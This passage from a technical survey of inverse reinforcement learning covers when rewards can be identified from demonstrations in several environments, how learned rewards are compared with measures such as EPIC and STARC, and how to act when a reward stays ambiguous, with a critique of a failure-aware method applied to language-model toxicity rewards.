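For the mouse with two levers, each reward that fits the original behaviour corresponds to some number $d$, the extra value of being in chamber 1. If $p$ is the share of lever 0 after someone swaps the wiring, the researcher can calculate

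$$d = \ln\frac{3p}{1-p}.$$

If 71% of the mouse's presses after the swap are on lever 0, $d$ is 2. Only one of the rewards that fitted the original behaviour also fits the new behaviour, up to an added constant.

### Experiments on an optimal demonstrator

Amin and Singh developed this idea for demonstrators who act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a cell $y$ and visit $y$ when that cell lies on a shortest path to $x$. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. In another maze, the agent chooses $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which also shows how the two rewards compare in size.

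An experimenter who could impose any dynamics at all would need surprisingly few experiments. The procedure has two stages.

1. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same method finds the worst state.
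2. In every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's position between worst and best. The experimenter homes in on it by repeated halving, for all states in parallel.

With 100 states, 7 experiments find the best state, 7 find the worst, and 7 more measure the rewards of all the other states to within 1% of the range. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The units of the reward remain unknown, as does whether the agent is indifferent to everything.

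In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin and Singh, now with Nan Jiang, split the reward into a part that changes from task to task and a constant part that covers things the person always cares about, such as health, money and staying within the law. A program acts for the person in a series of tasks, and a surprise occurs whenever it does worse than the person would have done. If the program can choose the tasks, it can identify the constant part efficiently. If it cannot, the number of surprises still has an upper limit, whatever the tasks are.

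### Two environments under soft optimality

A softly optimal demonstrator reveals more in each environment, so two environments can be enough. Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues covers two demonstrators who share a reward but face different dynamics or have different discount factors. By their Theorem 1, each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

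$$\lambda\log\pi_0(a \mid s) + v_0(s) - \gamma_0\sum_{s'}T_0(s' \mid s,a)\,v_0(s') = \lambda\log\pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}T_1(s' \mid s,a)\,v_1(s').$$

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this gives $|S||A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns. Adding matching constants to $v_0$ and $v_1$ always preserves the equations. If no other change does, either the two policies determine the reward up to a constant or no single reward explains both.

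Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run on the dynamics alone. For a shared discount factor, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

$$\text{rank}\,\big[\,E - \gamma P_0,\;\; E - \gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|S| - 1.$$

Each matrix has one row for every state-action pair. Each row of $E$ has a 1 in the column of the current state, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ hold the transition probabilities. The columns of $E - \gamma P_0$ span all the reward changes that are invisible in one environment, and those of $E - \gamma P_1$ span all the changes that are invisible in the other. Each set of changes has $|S|$ dimensions. The rank of the combined matrix is the number of dimensions the two sets cover together, so a rank of $2|S|-1$ means they overlap only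 in the constant rewards.

For the mouse, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the combined matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 1 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows stand for lever 0 and lever 1 in chamber 0, then lever 0 and lever 1 in chamber 1. The left half comes from the original wiring and the right half from the swapped one. The two columns on the left sum to 0.5 in every row, and so do the two on the right. This is the only linear dependence among the four columns, so the rank is 3, which equals $2 \times 2 - 1$.

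The condition held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in whether moves went astray 20% or 40% of the time.

### Changing only the discount factor

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also reveal the reward if one is more patient than the other. The more patient one gives more weight to where an action leads, so comparing their choices separates immediate from later rewards. This is why a higher $\gamma$ changed the choices of only one of the two mice described earlier.

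An experimenter cannot set an animal's patience directly, but could give each session a fixed probability of ending after every press. Later rewards would then count for less because they may never come. The animal would have to learn that probability, and its choices may shift by only a few percentage points, as the mouse's did.

Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough to identify the reward exactly when a single environment would be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. The example of the commuter who alternates between home and either the office or a café does not meet this condition. The commuter goes straight home from either place, so patience has no effect on the choice between them.

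### What no set of environments reveals

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the researcher uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an *exogenous variable*, one that changes independently of the person's actions and everything else in the environment. Weather is an example. A driver's choice of route doesn't make rain more likely, so adding 5 to the reward for every rainy day changes no decision. Watching drivers in wetter and drier cities therefore can't show whether they love rain or hate it.

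This ambiguity causes no trouble as long as the weather stays outside the driver's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask the less demanding question of whether every reward that fits the observed environments would give the right behaviour in one particular new environment. They prove that this holds if and only if watching the person in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

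Rolland and colleagues applied the test to a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm controls its capital but not its productivity, which rises and falls by itself. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so full recovery needs a rank of 799. Two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts gave a rank of only 552. The rewards that fitted both firms still predicted correctly how a firm would invest if its productivity were at least 15 times as volatile. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two firms determined it exactly, with no free constant.

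In a grid where wind pushes the agent, demonstrators from four environments with different winds gave all the available information about the reward, and a fifth environment added nothing. The recovered reward produced the best policy under winds that no demonstrator had faced.

### When two environments are too similar

The rank condition assumes that the researcher knows both policies exactly. Cao and colleagues had warned that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the solution. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which the result is as wrong as it can be.

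Their example has two states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the demonstrator does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount $\beta$.

Actions have no effect in the first of these environments, so a demonstrator picks each one half the time whether they like or hate state 1. In the other environment, with $\beta = 0.05$, a demonstrator who likes state 1 picks action 1 in state 0 about 51% of the time, and one who hates it does so about 49% of the time. A researcher would need around 2,000 visits to state 0 to separate these figures by two standard errors.

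The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward. With a limited record of their behaviour, an algorithm can return the negative of the true reward, and both demonstrators can still appear almost optimal under it.

Suppose a new environment lets the agent in state 0 either stay or move to state 1, which it can never leave. (The paper's formula attaches this choice to state 1, but the published figures match the version here.) At each step, the agent in state 0 moves with probability 0.79 under the true reward and 0.04 under the recovered reward. Averaged over the two starting states, an agent following the recovered reward loses about 4.81 out of a best possible value of 16.2, with variety bonuses included.

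Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of how different two environments are. The reward changes that are invisible in an environment form a flat space, like a line or plane but with more dimensions. *Principal angles* measure the tilt between two such spaces. The smallest angle is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant rewards. The next one, $\theta_2$, measures how close the spaces come to sharing any other reward change. The rank condition only requires $\theta_2$ to be above zero. It is 53 degrees for the mouse's two wirings, but only about 2 degrees in the example with $\beta = 0.05$.

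They prove a guarantee for two demonstrators in different environments. If both are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then a policy trained on that reward under any dynamics loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of the true reward, where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. The difference between 53 degrees and 2 degrees alone makes this bound about 750 times weaker. The constants can be worse still. With ordinary entropy, $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards no larger than 1, their explicit bound contains the factor $e^{20}$, about 485 million. It shows what matters for transfer, but nobody could use it to decide how much data to collect. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that it describes the worst case and may be improvable.

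Their simulations are consistent with the role of the angle. They learned rewards from two demonstrators on a windy grid, each with wind from a different direction, using between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. Stronger wind made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then worked better under wind from a third direction and with the meanings of the actions rearranged.

### Small changes after watching one environment

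A further guarantee by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour needs only one demonstrator. It limits the loss under new dynamics $P$ to

$$\varepsilon_P = \frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}.$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards that the researcher considers possible. If the dynamics barely change, $\theta_{\max}$ is small and so is the second term.

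This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's earlier result about small changes in the dynamics, but that result concerns rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state. For one state and action, let $T$ and $T'$ be the old and new transition probabilities. The old behaviour depends on $R$ only through the average $\sum_{s'} T(s')R(s')$. If $T'$ differs from $T$, one can choose $R$ so that this average keeps its required value while $\sum_{s'} T'(s')R(s')$ takes any value. The average reward under the new dynamics is therefore arbitrary wherever they differ from the old ones, as in the example of the commuter's ferry.

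The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use rewards that depend only on the state and action, so there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes. They also limit the size of the rewards through $D$. Without a limit, a small change in the dynamics could be multiplied by a very large reward.

Skalse and Abate also use a different measure, which compares how two rewards rank policies after adjusting for scale. If one reward gives 0.001 more for turning left and another gives 0.001 more for turning right, with nothing else at stake, the two are as far apart as possible on this measure, even though using the wrong one loses only 0.001 per turn. Skalse and Abate show that, for this reason, their conclusion still holds when the size of rewards is limited. The reversed ranking matters for learning what a person prefers, but it can often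 be ignored when the only goal is to make good decisions.

If rewards depend on outcomes, two environments may not be enough. Each environment reveals at most one average reward over an action's possible outcomes. Identifying the rewards for an action with five outcomes therefore requires at least five environments whose outcome probabilities differ enough.

### Choosing which environments to watch

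Some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, so the choice of environments matters. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an experimenter with a limited set of options, such as mazes with movable walls. At each step, the experimenter picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of possible rewards, whatever the agent does there. They prove that this rule eliminates nearly as much as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more experiments.

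They ran the experiment on a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and 0 elsewhere. The best method that used a single maze got at least one cell wrong by more than 5, even after they tried 100 random mazes and ten settings of the penalty on large rewards.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study softly optimal demonstrators whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their two-phase algorithm chooses environments from a fixed list.

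1. It cycles through the whole list until it has a rough estimate of the weights.
2. It then calculates, for each environment, how strongly behaviour there would respond to small changes in the weights. It requests the next demonstrations where behaviour responds most to the changes that the data so far leave most uncertain.

They prove that after the cycling phase, the loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects only the cycling phase. For environments not on the list, the bound has an extra term for features of the reward that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that term.

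Villin and colleagues compared methods on artificial problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available environments. The table shows each method's loss, multiplied by 100, in the worst of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The middle column covers sets of environments that all differ from one another by similar amounts, and the right-hand column covers sets that mix similar and unusual environments.

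| Method | Evenly different | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier active method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Watching a person in several environments matters most when the environments differ from one another to a similar degree, and choosing among them then adds little. In the mixed sets, choosing clearly helps, because cycling through the environments wastes demonstrations on ones that reveal the same things.

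The version that skips the cycling phase did best, although the proof requires that phase. In practice nobody can calculate how long the phase should last, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for it. When there were 100 random mazes to choose from, choosing actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match cycling with 100.

It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. A softly optimal agent wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that it has no preference among the ordinary cells. These demonstrations therefore help identify the reward, even though they are useless as examples of good performance.

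All the demonstrators in these tests were simulated and followed exactly the behavioural model that the algorithm assumed. The method also requires solving the forward problem in each environment, which limits it to small problems for now.

### When the other player is the environment

In a two-player game, changing one player's strategy works like changing the dynamics for the other. Suppose a poacher gains 3 at site A and 2 at site B, but loses $c$ if a ranger is there. If the ranger visits each site half the time, the expected loss is the same at both. The poacher then picks site A 73% of the time whether $c$ is 1 or 5, so $c$ can't be inferred from any amount of data under this patrol pattern. If the ranger instead visits site A 80% of the time and site B 20%, the poacher picks site A 60% of the time if $c = 1$ and 12% if $c = 5$.

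Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a softly optimal follower responds. They prove that for some of these games, no matter which fixed strategy the leader uses while collecting data, no algorithm can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, even from unlimited data. The loss is how much the leader loses by planning with a wrong estimate of the follower's reward.

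They have the leader vary its strategy, each time picking the one expected to reveal most about the follower. After a warm-up phase, the leader's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ further rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every game. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many rounds, whereas in the single-person setting of Villin and colleagues it takes only twice as many demonstrations.

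In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method of Bergerault and colleagues roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that learned from a leader already playing an equilibrium strategy. The theory covers only games in which each player makes one move per round. Games with many steps remain an open problem.

### Does the reward stay the same?

Nearly all these methods assume that the reward does not change between environments. This is most plausible when the same person is observed in each one, since different people, such as drivers in two cities, may want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person in an environment that changes over time, such as a financial market.

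The data can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong. Watching the mouse under two wirings gives four numbers, the share of presses on lever 0 in each chamber under each wiring, but its reward has only three unknowns apart from the constant. Any reward that explains the original behaviour predicts that, after the swap, this share will be the same in both chambers. If the mouse instead chooses lever 0 for 71% of its presses in one chamber and 50% in the other, no single reward can explain its behaviour under both wirings.

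This check misses some changes. Suppose the mouse cares only about the levers, but the rewiring unsettles it, and it starts pressing lever 0 in both chambers 40% of the time instead of 25%. The formula then gives $d = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the mouse likes chamber 1. A third wiring would provide further checks without adding unknowns, as long as the mouse's reward stopped changing.

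A reward can also seem to change even when the person's tastes stay the same. Suppose a commuter who chooses the ferry gets a reward of −1 if it sails and −5 if the operator cancels it. The average reward for choosing the ferry is −1.4 if the operator cancels 10% of sailings and −1.8 if it cancels 20%. A model whose reward depends only on the state and action treats these as two different rewards. The researcher can avoid this by making "stranded at the pier" a separate state with its own reward, but has to know that being stranded is what bothers the commuter.

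When the two environments are similar, even a slight change in the demonstrator's tastes can mislead the researcher. In the example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with $\beta = 0.05$, suppose the demonstrator's liking for action 0 in state 0 grows by just 0.1 between the two environments. The share of action 1 there falls from 51% to 49%, and the researcher infers that the demonstrator hates state 1. Very different environments avoid this problem, but the demonstrator's tastes are also more likely to change between them. A driver who moves from a quiet town to a large city faces very different roads, and may also come to mind traffic less.

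## What can be done with a reward that stays ambiguous?

Researchers often have records of behaviour from only one environment and don't already know the reward for any action, so many rewards still fit the records. How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for.

### When ambiguity is harmless

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that can go to three places, A, B and C. A person likes A best, then B, then C, but an algorithm learns the order A, C, B. An agent that follows the learned reward goes to A, as the person would want. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the person's least favourite.

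Skalse and Abate turn this idea into a formal test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a person with reward $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, such as their full policy. Let $g(R)$ be what the researcher wants to calculate, such as the best policy in some environment. The application $g$ tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. Rewards that the data cannot tell apart must all give the same answer.

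In the example of the mouse with two levers, $d$, the extra value of being in chamber 1, is unknown. A keeper who wants to press the levers on the mouse's behalf can use any value of $d$ with the original wiring, because lever 1 is always better by $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$. If someone swaps the wiring, lever 0 is better by $d - 1.099$, so the keeper should press lever 1 if $d$ is 0 and lever 0 if $d$ is 2. Even then the keeper doesn't need the exact value, because learning that $d$ is above 1.1 would be enough to choose lever 0.

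Skalse and Abate also prove that anything calculated from a data source is at least as ambiguous as the source. A method that estimates the policy and then computes a reward from it therefore can't narrow the set of possible rewards further than the policy does, however large its network, unless the researcher adds an assumption or other data.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a researcher may also want to know how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting one from the other is a poor measure, because the result depends on the units and barely changes when the signs of a very small reward are reversed. The expected value difference instead scores a policy trained on the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that a bad score may come from a flaw in the policy's training rather than in the reward, and that the score covers only the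 environment used for the test.

Their alternative is equivalent-policy invariant comparison (EPIC), which compares the rewards directly. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all independent of one another. If shaping raises the potential of $s'$, the increase in $R(s,a,s')$ cancels against a decrease in $\gamma R(s',A,S')$. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen mix of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 to 1. Using a correlation removes the effect of units and added constants.

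The coverage distribution can determine the result. Here are the distances between the mouse's rewards for $d = 0$ and $d = 2$, written as tables of chambers and levers.

| Transitions in the comparison | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Those possible with the original wiring | 0 |
| All transitions, with equal weight | 0.67 |
| Those possible with the swapped wiring | 1 |

Gleave and colleagues prove a guarantee about lost performance. If the true reward is $R_A$ and an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$, it loses at most

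$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$K$ must be large enough that every transition made by either best policy has, in the coverage distribution, at least $1/K$ of the probability that the policy gives it. After the swap, no value of $K$ meets this condition for the distance of 0 in the table, so that distance guarantees nothing. With all transitions weighted equally, $K = 8$ is enough for both wirings, but the bound is loose. After the swap it is more than 170, while the actual loss is about 2.2.

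Including impossible transitions can make EPIC distances misleading. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Impossible transitions can also dominate the correlation. If two rewards assign a million to the same impossible transition, their EPIC distance is close to 0 even if they differ on every possible transition.

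Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, avoid this by using the environment's dynamics. One version of their standardised reward comparison works as follows.

1. Canonicalise: choose any policy and replace each reward with the ordinary advantage of each action under that policy. This removes shaping and any redistribution of reward between an action's possible outcomes.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its overall size, which removes the units.
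3. Measure: take half the straight-line distance between the two results, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

For the mouse, suppose the chosen policy always presses lever 0. With the original wiring, both rewards give lever 1 an advantage of 1.099 in each chamber, so the distance between them is 0. With the swapped wiring, the advantage of lever 1 is still 1.099 for $d = 0$ but is −0.901 for $d = 2$. After normalisation the two advantages are exact opposites, so the distance is 1. Skalse and Abate use a distance of this kind for their results on changed dynamics.

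The guarantee covers any two policies, including ones that are far from optimal. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under $R_1$ and $R_2$. If $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,D_{\text{STARC}}(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed positive multiple of the distance. A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and Skalse and colleagues prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property when the loss is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The disadvantage of STARC is that each distance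 applies to a single environment.

Both measures compare two known rewards, but nobody knows a real person's true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in larger clusters of similar ones. Similarity is weak evidence when the data leave the reward ambiguous, since methods that all favour small rewards can produce the same wrong answer.

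### Keeping every reward that fits

An algorithm can return the whole feasible reward set instead of picking one reward. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits this idea to Metelli and colleagues (2021).

The advantage of the set is that it includes every reward consistent with the data, provided the demonstrator is optimal. Metelli and colleagues (2023) gave an algorithm that estimates a version of it accurately when the researcher can sample the demonstrator's action, or an action's outcome, in any state. The number of samples it needs grows at most with the square of the number of states. For a road network with 200 million segments, that square is $4 \times 10^{16}$. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the set can't be estimated efficiently when the number of states is very large or infinite, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. A decision-maker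 also needs a rule for using the set.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace membership of the set with a score,

$$J^*(r) - J^{\pi_E}(r),$$

which is how much the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ falls short of the best possible performance under $r$. Every reward in the feasible set scores 0, and a lower score means that the reward is more compatible with the demonstrations. Suppose a driver always takes the ring road. A reward that rates the town route 0.1 higher than the ring road scores 0.1, and one that rates it 0.8 higher scores 0.8. The feasible set excludes both, but a researcher who allows for small mistakes could accept the one that scores 0.1.

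Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, classifies proposed rewards by this score. The exploration it needs to reach accuracy $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. In small environments, the exploration needed also grows with the square of the number of states. If the dynamics and reward are linear in $k$ known features, it grows with $k^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. A version for stored records, so far limited to small environments, needs more data when some situations are rare in the records.

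The score has a weakness: by definition, it depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying a reward by 0.01 divides its score by 100, so the reward that scored 0.8 would score 0.008, although the town route would still earn more reward. Low scores are meaningful only if the researcher fixes the scale of the rewards first.

### Choosing one reward by a fixed rule

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, return a single reward, the smallest one that explains a softly optimal policy. They choose the value function $v$ that minimises

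$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big)^2\Big],$$

where the average weights each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. The expression in the large brackets is Cao and colleagues' formula for all the rewards that fit. Exactly one of them has the smallest average square, so two researchers with the same policy, dynamics and discount factor will report the same reward.

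For the mouse, this canonical reward has $d = 0.44$. The rewards for levers 0 and 1 are −0.99 and −0.11 in chamber 0, and −0.55 and 0.33 in chamber 1. The method gives the same answer whether the mouse's true $d$ is 0, 2 or 5. Belomestny and colleagues state that the rule selects a representative of the rewards that fit and does not remove the ambiguity.

Their procedure first estimates the policy by penalised maximum likelihood, then solves the least-squares problem. They prove that the squared error of the estimated reward shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+m)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $m$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ measures how smoothly the action values vary. With $\beta = 2$, halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data for 4 variables and about 16 times as much for 12. The error is measured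 from the canonical reward, so for a mouse with $d = 2$ the estimate converges to the wrong reward.

### Averaging over candidates or preparing for the worst

In a Bayesian method, the choice between rewards that fit equally well depends on the prior. If the researcher starts by treating all values of $d$ from 0 to 5 as equally likely, they remain equally likely after a million presses. The average value of $d$ is then 2.5, so with the swapped wiring the keeper should press lever 0, which is better by 1.4 on average. A bell-shaped prior centred on 0 would favour lever 1 instead. The posterior at least shows how much is still uncertain, which a single canonical reward does not.

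Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, avoid the prior by preparing for the worst case. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of remaining rewards and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$, they choose

$$x^* \in \arg\min_x\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r,x).$$

They call the worst-case loss of this decision the *uninformativeness* of the data for the application. If this loss is small, the researcher can act despite the ambiguity. Otherwise, the researcher must get more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Uninformativeness measures how much harm the ambiguity could do, whereas Skalse and Abate's test gives only a yes or no.

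In the swapped box, always pressing lever 0 loses up to 1.10 per press, when $d$ is 0. Always pressing lever 1 loses up to 3.90, when $d$ is 5. The worst-case rule is to press lever 0 on a randomly chosen 78% of occasions, which loses 0.86 per press on average at either extreme. The table compares the rules when $d$ may be anything from 0 to 5, with losses measured in the mouse's own reward.

| Rule | Presses on lever 0 | Average loss per press | Largest loss per press |
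|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical least-squares reward | 0% | 1.52 | 3.90 |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely | 100% | 0.12 | 1.10 |
| Worst case | 78% | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The average treats all values of $d$ as equally likely, which favours the Bayesian rule because that is also its prior. The worst-case rule limits the largest possible loss but has a higher average loss, and extreme candidates determine its decision. If $d$ could be any number, the loss from any decision could be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli prevent this by restricting every reward to lie between 0 and 1, but that restriction is an assumption about the person.

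The safest reward to report may be one that does not fit the data. Suppose the evidence shows that a driver values scenery at either 1 or −1. Reporting 0 limits the error to 1, while reporting either possible value risks an error of 2. Lazzati and Metelli call this result counterintuitive, since earlier methods were all designed to find a reward that fits the data. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, covers the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another.

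### Comparisons and bad demonstrations

Other kinds of evidence can shrink the set before anyone has to choose. Lazzati and Metelli write each piece of evidence as a set of rewards that agree with it, and keep only the rewards that belong to all the sets. If a person prefers trajectory $\tau_2$ to $\tau_1$, for example, every remaining reward must satisfy $R(\tau_1) \le R(\tau_2)$, where $R(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. If the person chooses $\tau_1$ with a known probability $q$, a stronger condition applies:

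$$q = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}.$$

This fixes the exact difference between the two totals, on the assumption that people compare trajectories in this softly optimal way.

Comparing trajectories that start in different chambers can reveal the mouse's $d$, but comparing endless trajectories from the same starting state cannot, because potential shaping changes all their discounted totals by the same amount. Suppose the mouse chooses its starting chamber, and a machine then presses lever 1 forever with the original wiring. The discounted totals from the two chambers differ by exactly $d$. A single choice of chamber 1 suggests only that $d$ is positive, but if the mouse picks chamber 1 88% of the time, $d$ is 2.

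Demonstrations labelled as bad also constrain the reward, because it should rank them below good ones. If a driver tries a street they usually avoid and calls the trip a mistake, ignorance of the street no longer explains why they avoid it. But the label doesn't show how bad the trip was or which part of it was the problem, and a wrong label can exclude the true reward.

### Failures as evidence about language models

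In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) present failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for failures of the learned reward itself. They distinguish it from the method of Shiarlis and colleagues (2016), which learns from robot trajectories already marked as failures. They applied their method to small language models trained with reinforcement learning to produce less toxic text. For each prompt, they paired the trained model's answer with the original model's and treated the trained model's answer as preferred, which gave 20,000 pairs for each family of models.

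A standard method learns a reward that scores each preferred text higher than the rejected text in its pair by some margin. Patel and colleagues train an additional part of the reward on the pairs that the current reward gets wrong or scores almost equally, using a larger margin or a heavier penalty. They present a proof that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that it makes the reward more identifiable.

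The proof does not support that conclusion. If a reward gives every preferred text a lead of at least 0.8, doubling the reward raises the lead to at least 1.6. A larger margin therefore excludes small rewards but does not exclude any ranking of the texts. The margin can also be rescaled together with the weights, as acknowledged in the paper's appendix. For the likelihood-based version, the proof compares the set of rewards whose loss stays below a fixed threshold before and after failures are penalised more heavily. Doubling the entire loss would also shrink that set, without adding any information.

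The experiments support the same conclusion. In the table, a higher area under the curve means that the reward is better at telling the preferred text in each pair from the other. The STARC distance compares the learned reward with the one used to train the language model, Pythia-410M. The simplified form used here ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | Area under the curve | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
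| Standard, maximum margin | 0.894 | 0.686 ± 0.002 |
| Standard, maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 ± 0.003 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels, maximum margin | 0.904 | 0.669 ± 0.007 |
| Failures found from toxicity labels, maximum entropy | 0.909 | 0.628 ± 0.016 |
| Failures found from small margins, maximum margin | 0.898 | 0.850 ± 0.037 |
| Failures found from small margins, maximum entropy | 0.922 | 0.822 ± 0.011 |

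Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest to the true reward and that results varied less between runs, but their table contradicts both claims. The versions that find failures from small margins were further from the true reward than the standard methods, and results from all four failure-aware versions varied more between runs. Only the versions with toxicity labels came closer, and those labels add information about what the true reward measures.

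The method can still be useful for training. When Patel and colleagues retrained a language model with a failure-aware reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% with a standard learned reward and 4% with the true reward. They also report that the method can do worse than standard methods when few pairs contrast a toxic text with a harmless one.

### Which errors shrink with more data

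The fast rates that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove for weighted sums of features concern errors that affect behaviour. Let $\theta_*$ be the weights that would best fit unlimited data, and $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $n$ trajectories. The quantity that shrinks is

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_*)^\top H\,(\hat\theta - \theta_*),$$

where the matrix $H$ records how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from $\theta_*$. The main theorem assumes that every change in the weights affects the fit. If some changes do not, the analysis can cover only the combinations of weights that affect behaviour.

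Under that assumption, classical large-sample theory gives an average error of about $\lambda k/n$ for $k$ features and $n$ trajectories, provided that transitions are deterministic and some choice of weights explains the behaviour exactly. With 10 features, $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 trajectories, the error is about 0.01. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an upper bound of this order for finite samples, and show that no estimator can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Their upper bound can be larger when transitions are random, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach the best possible rate.

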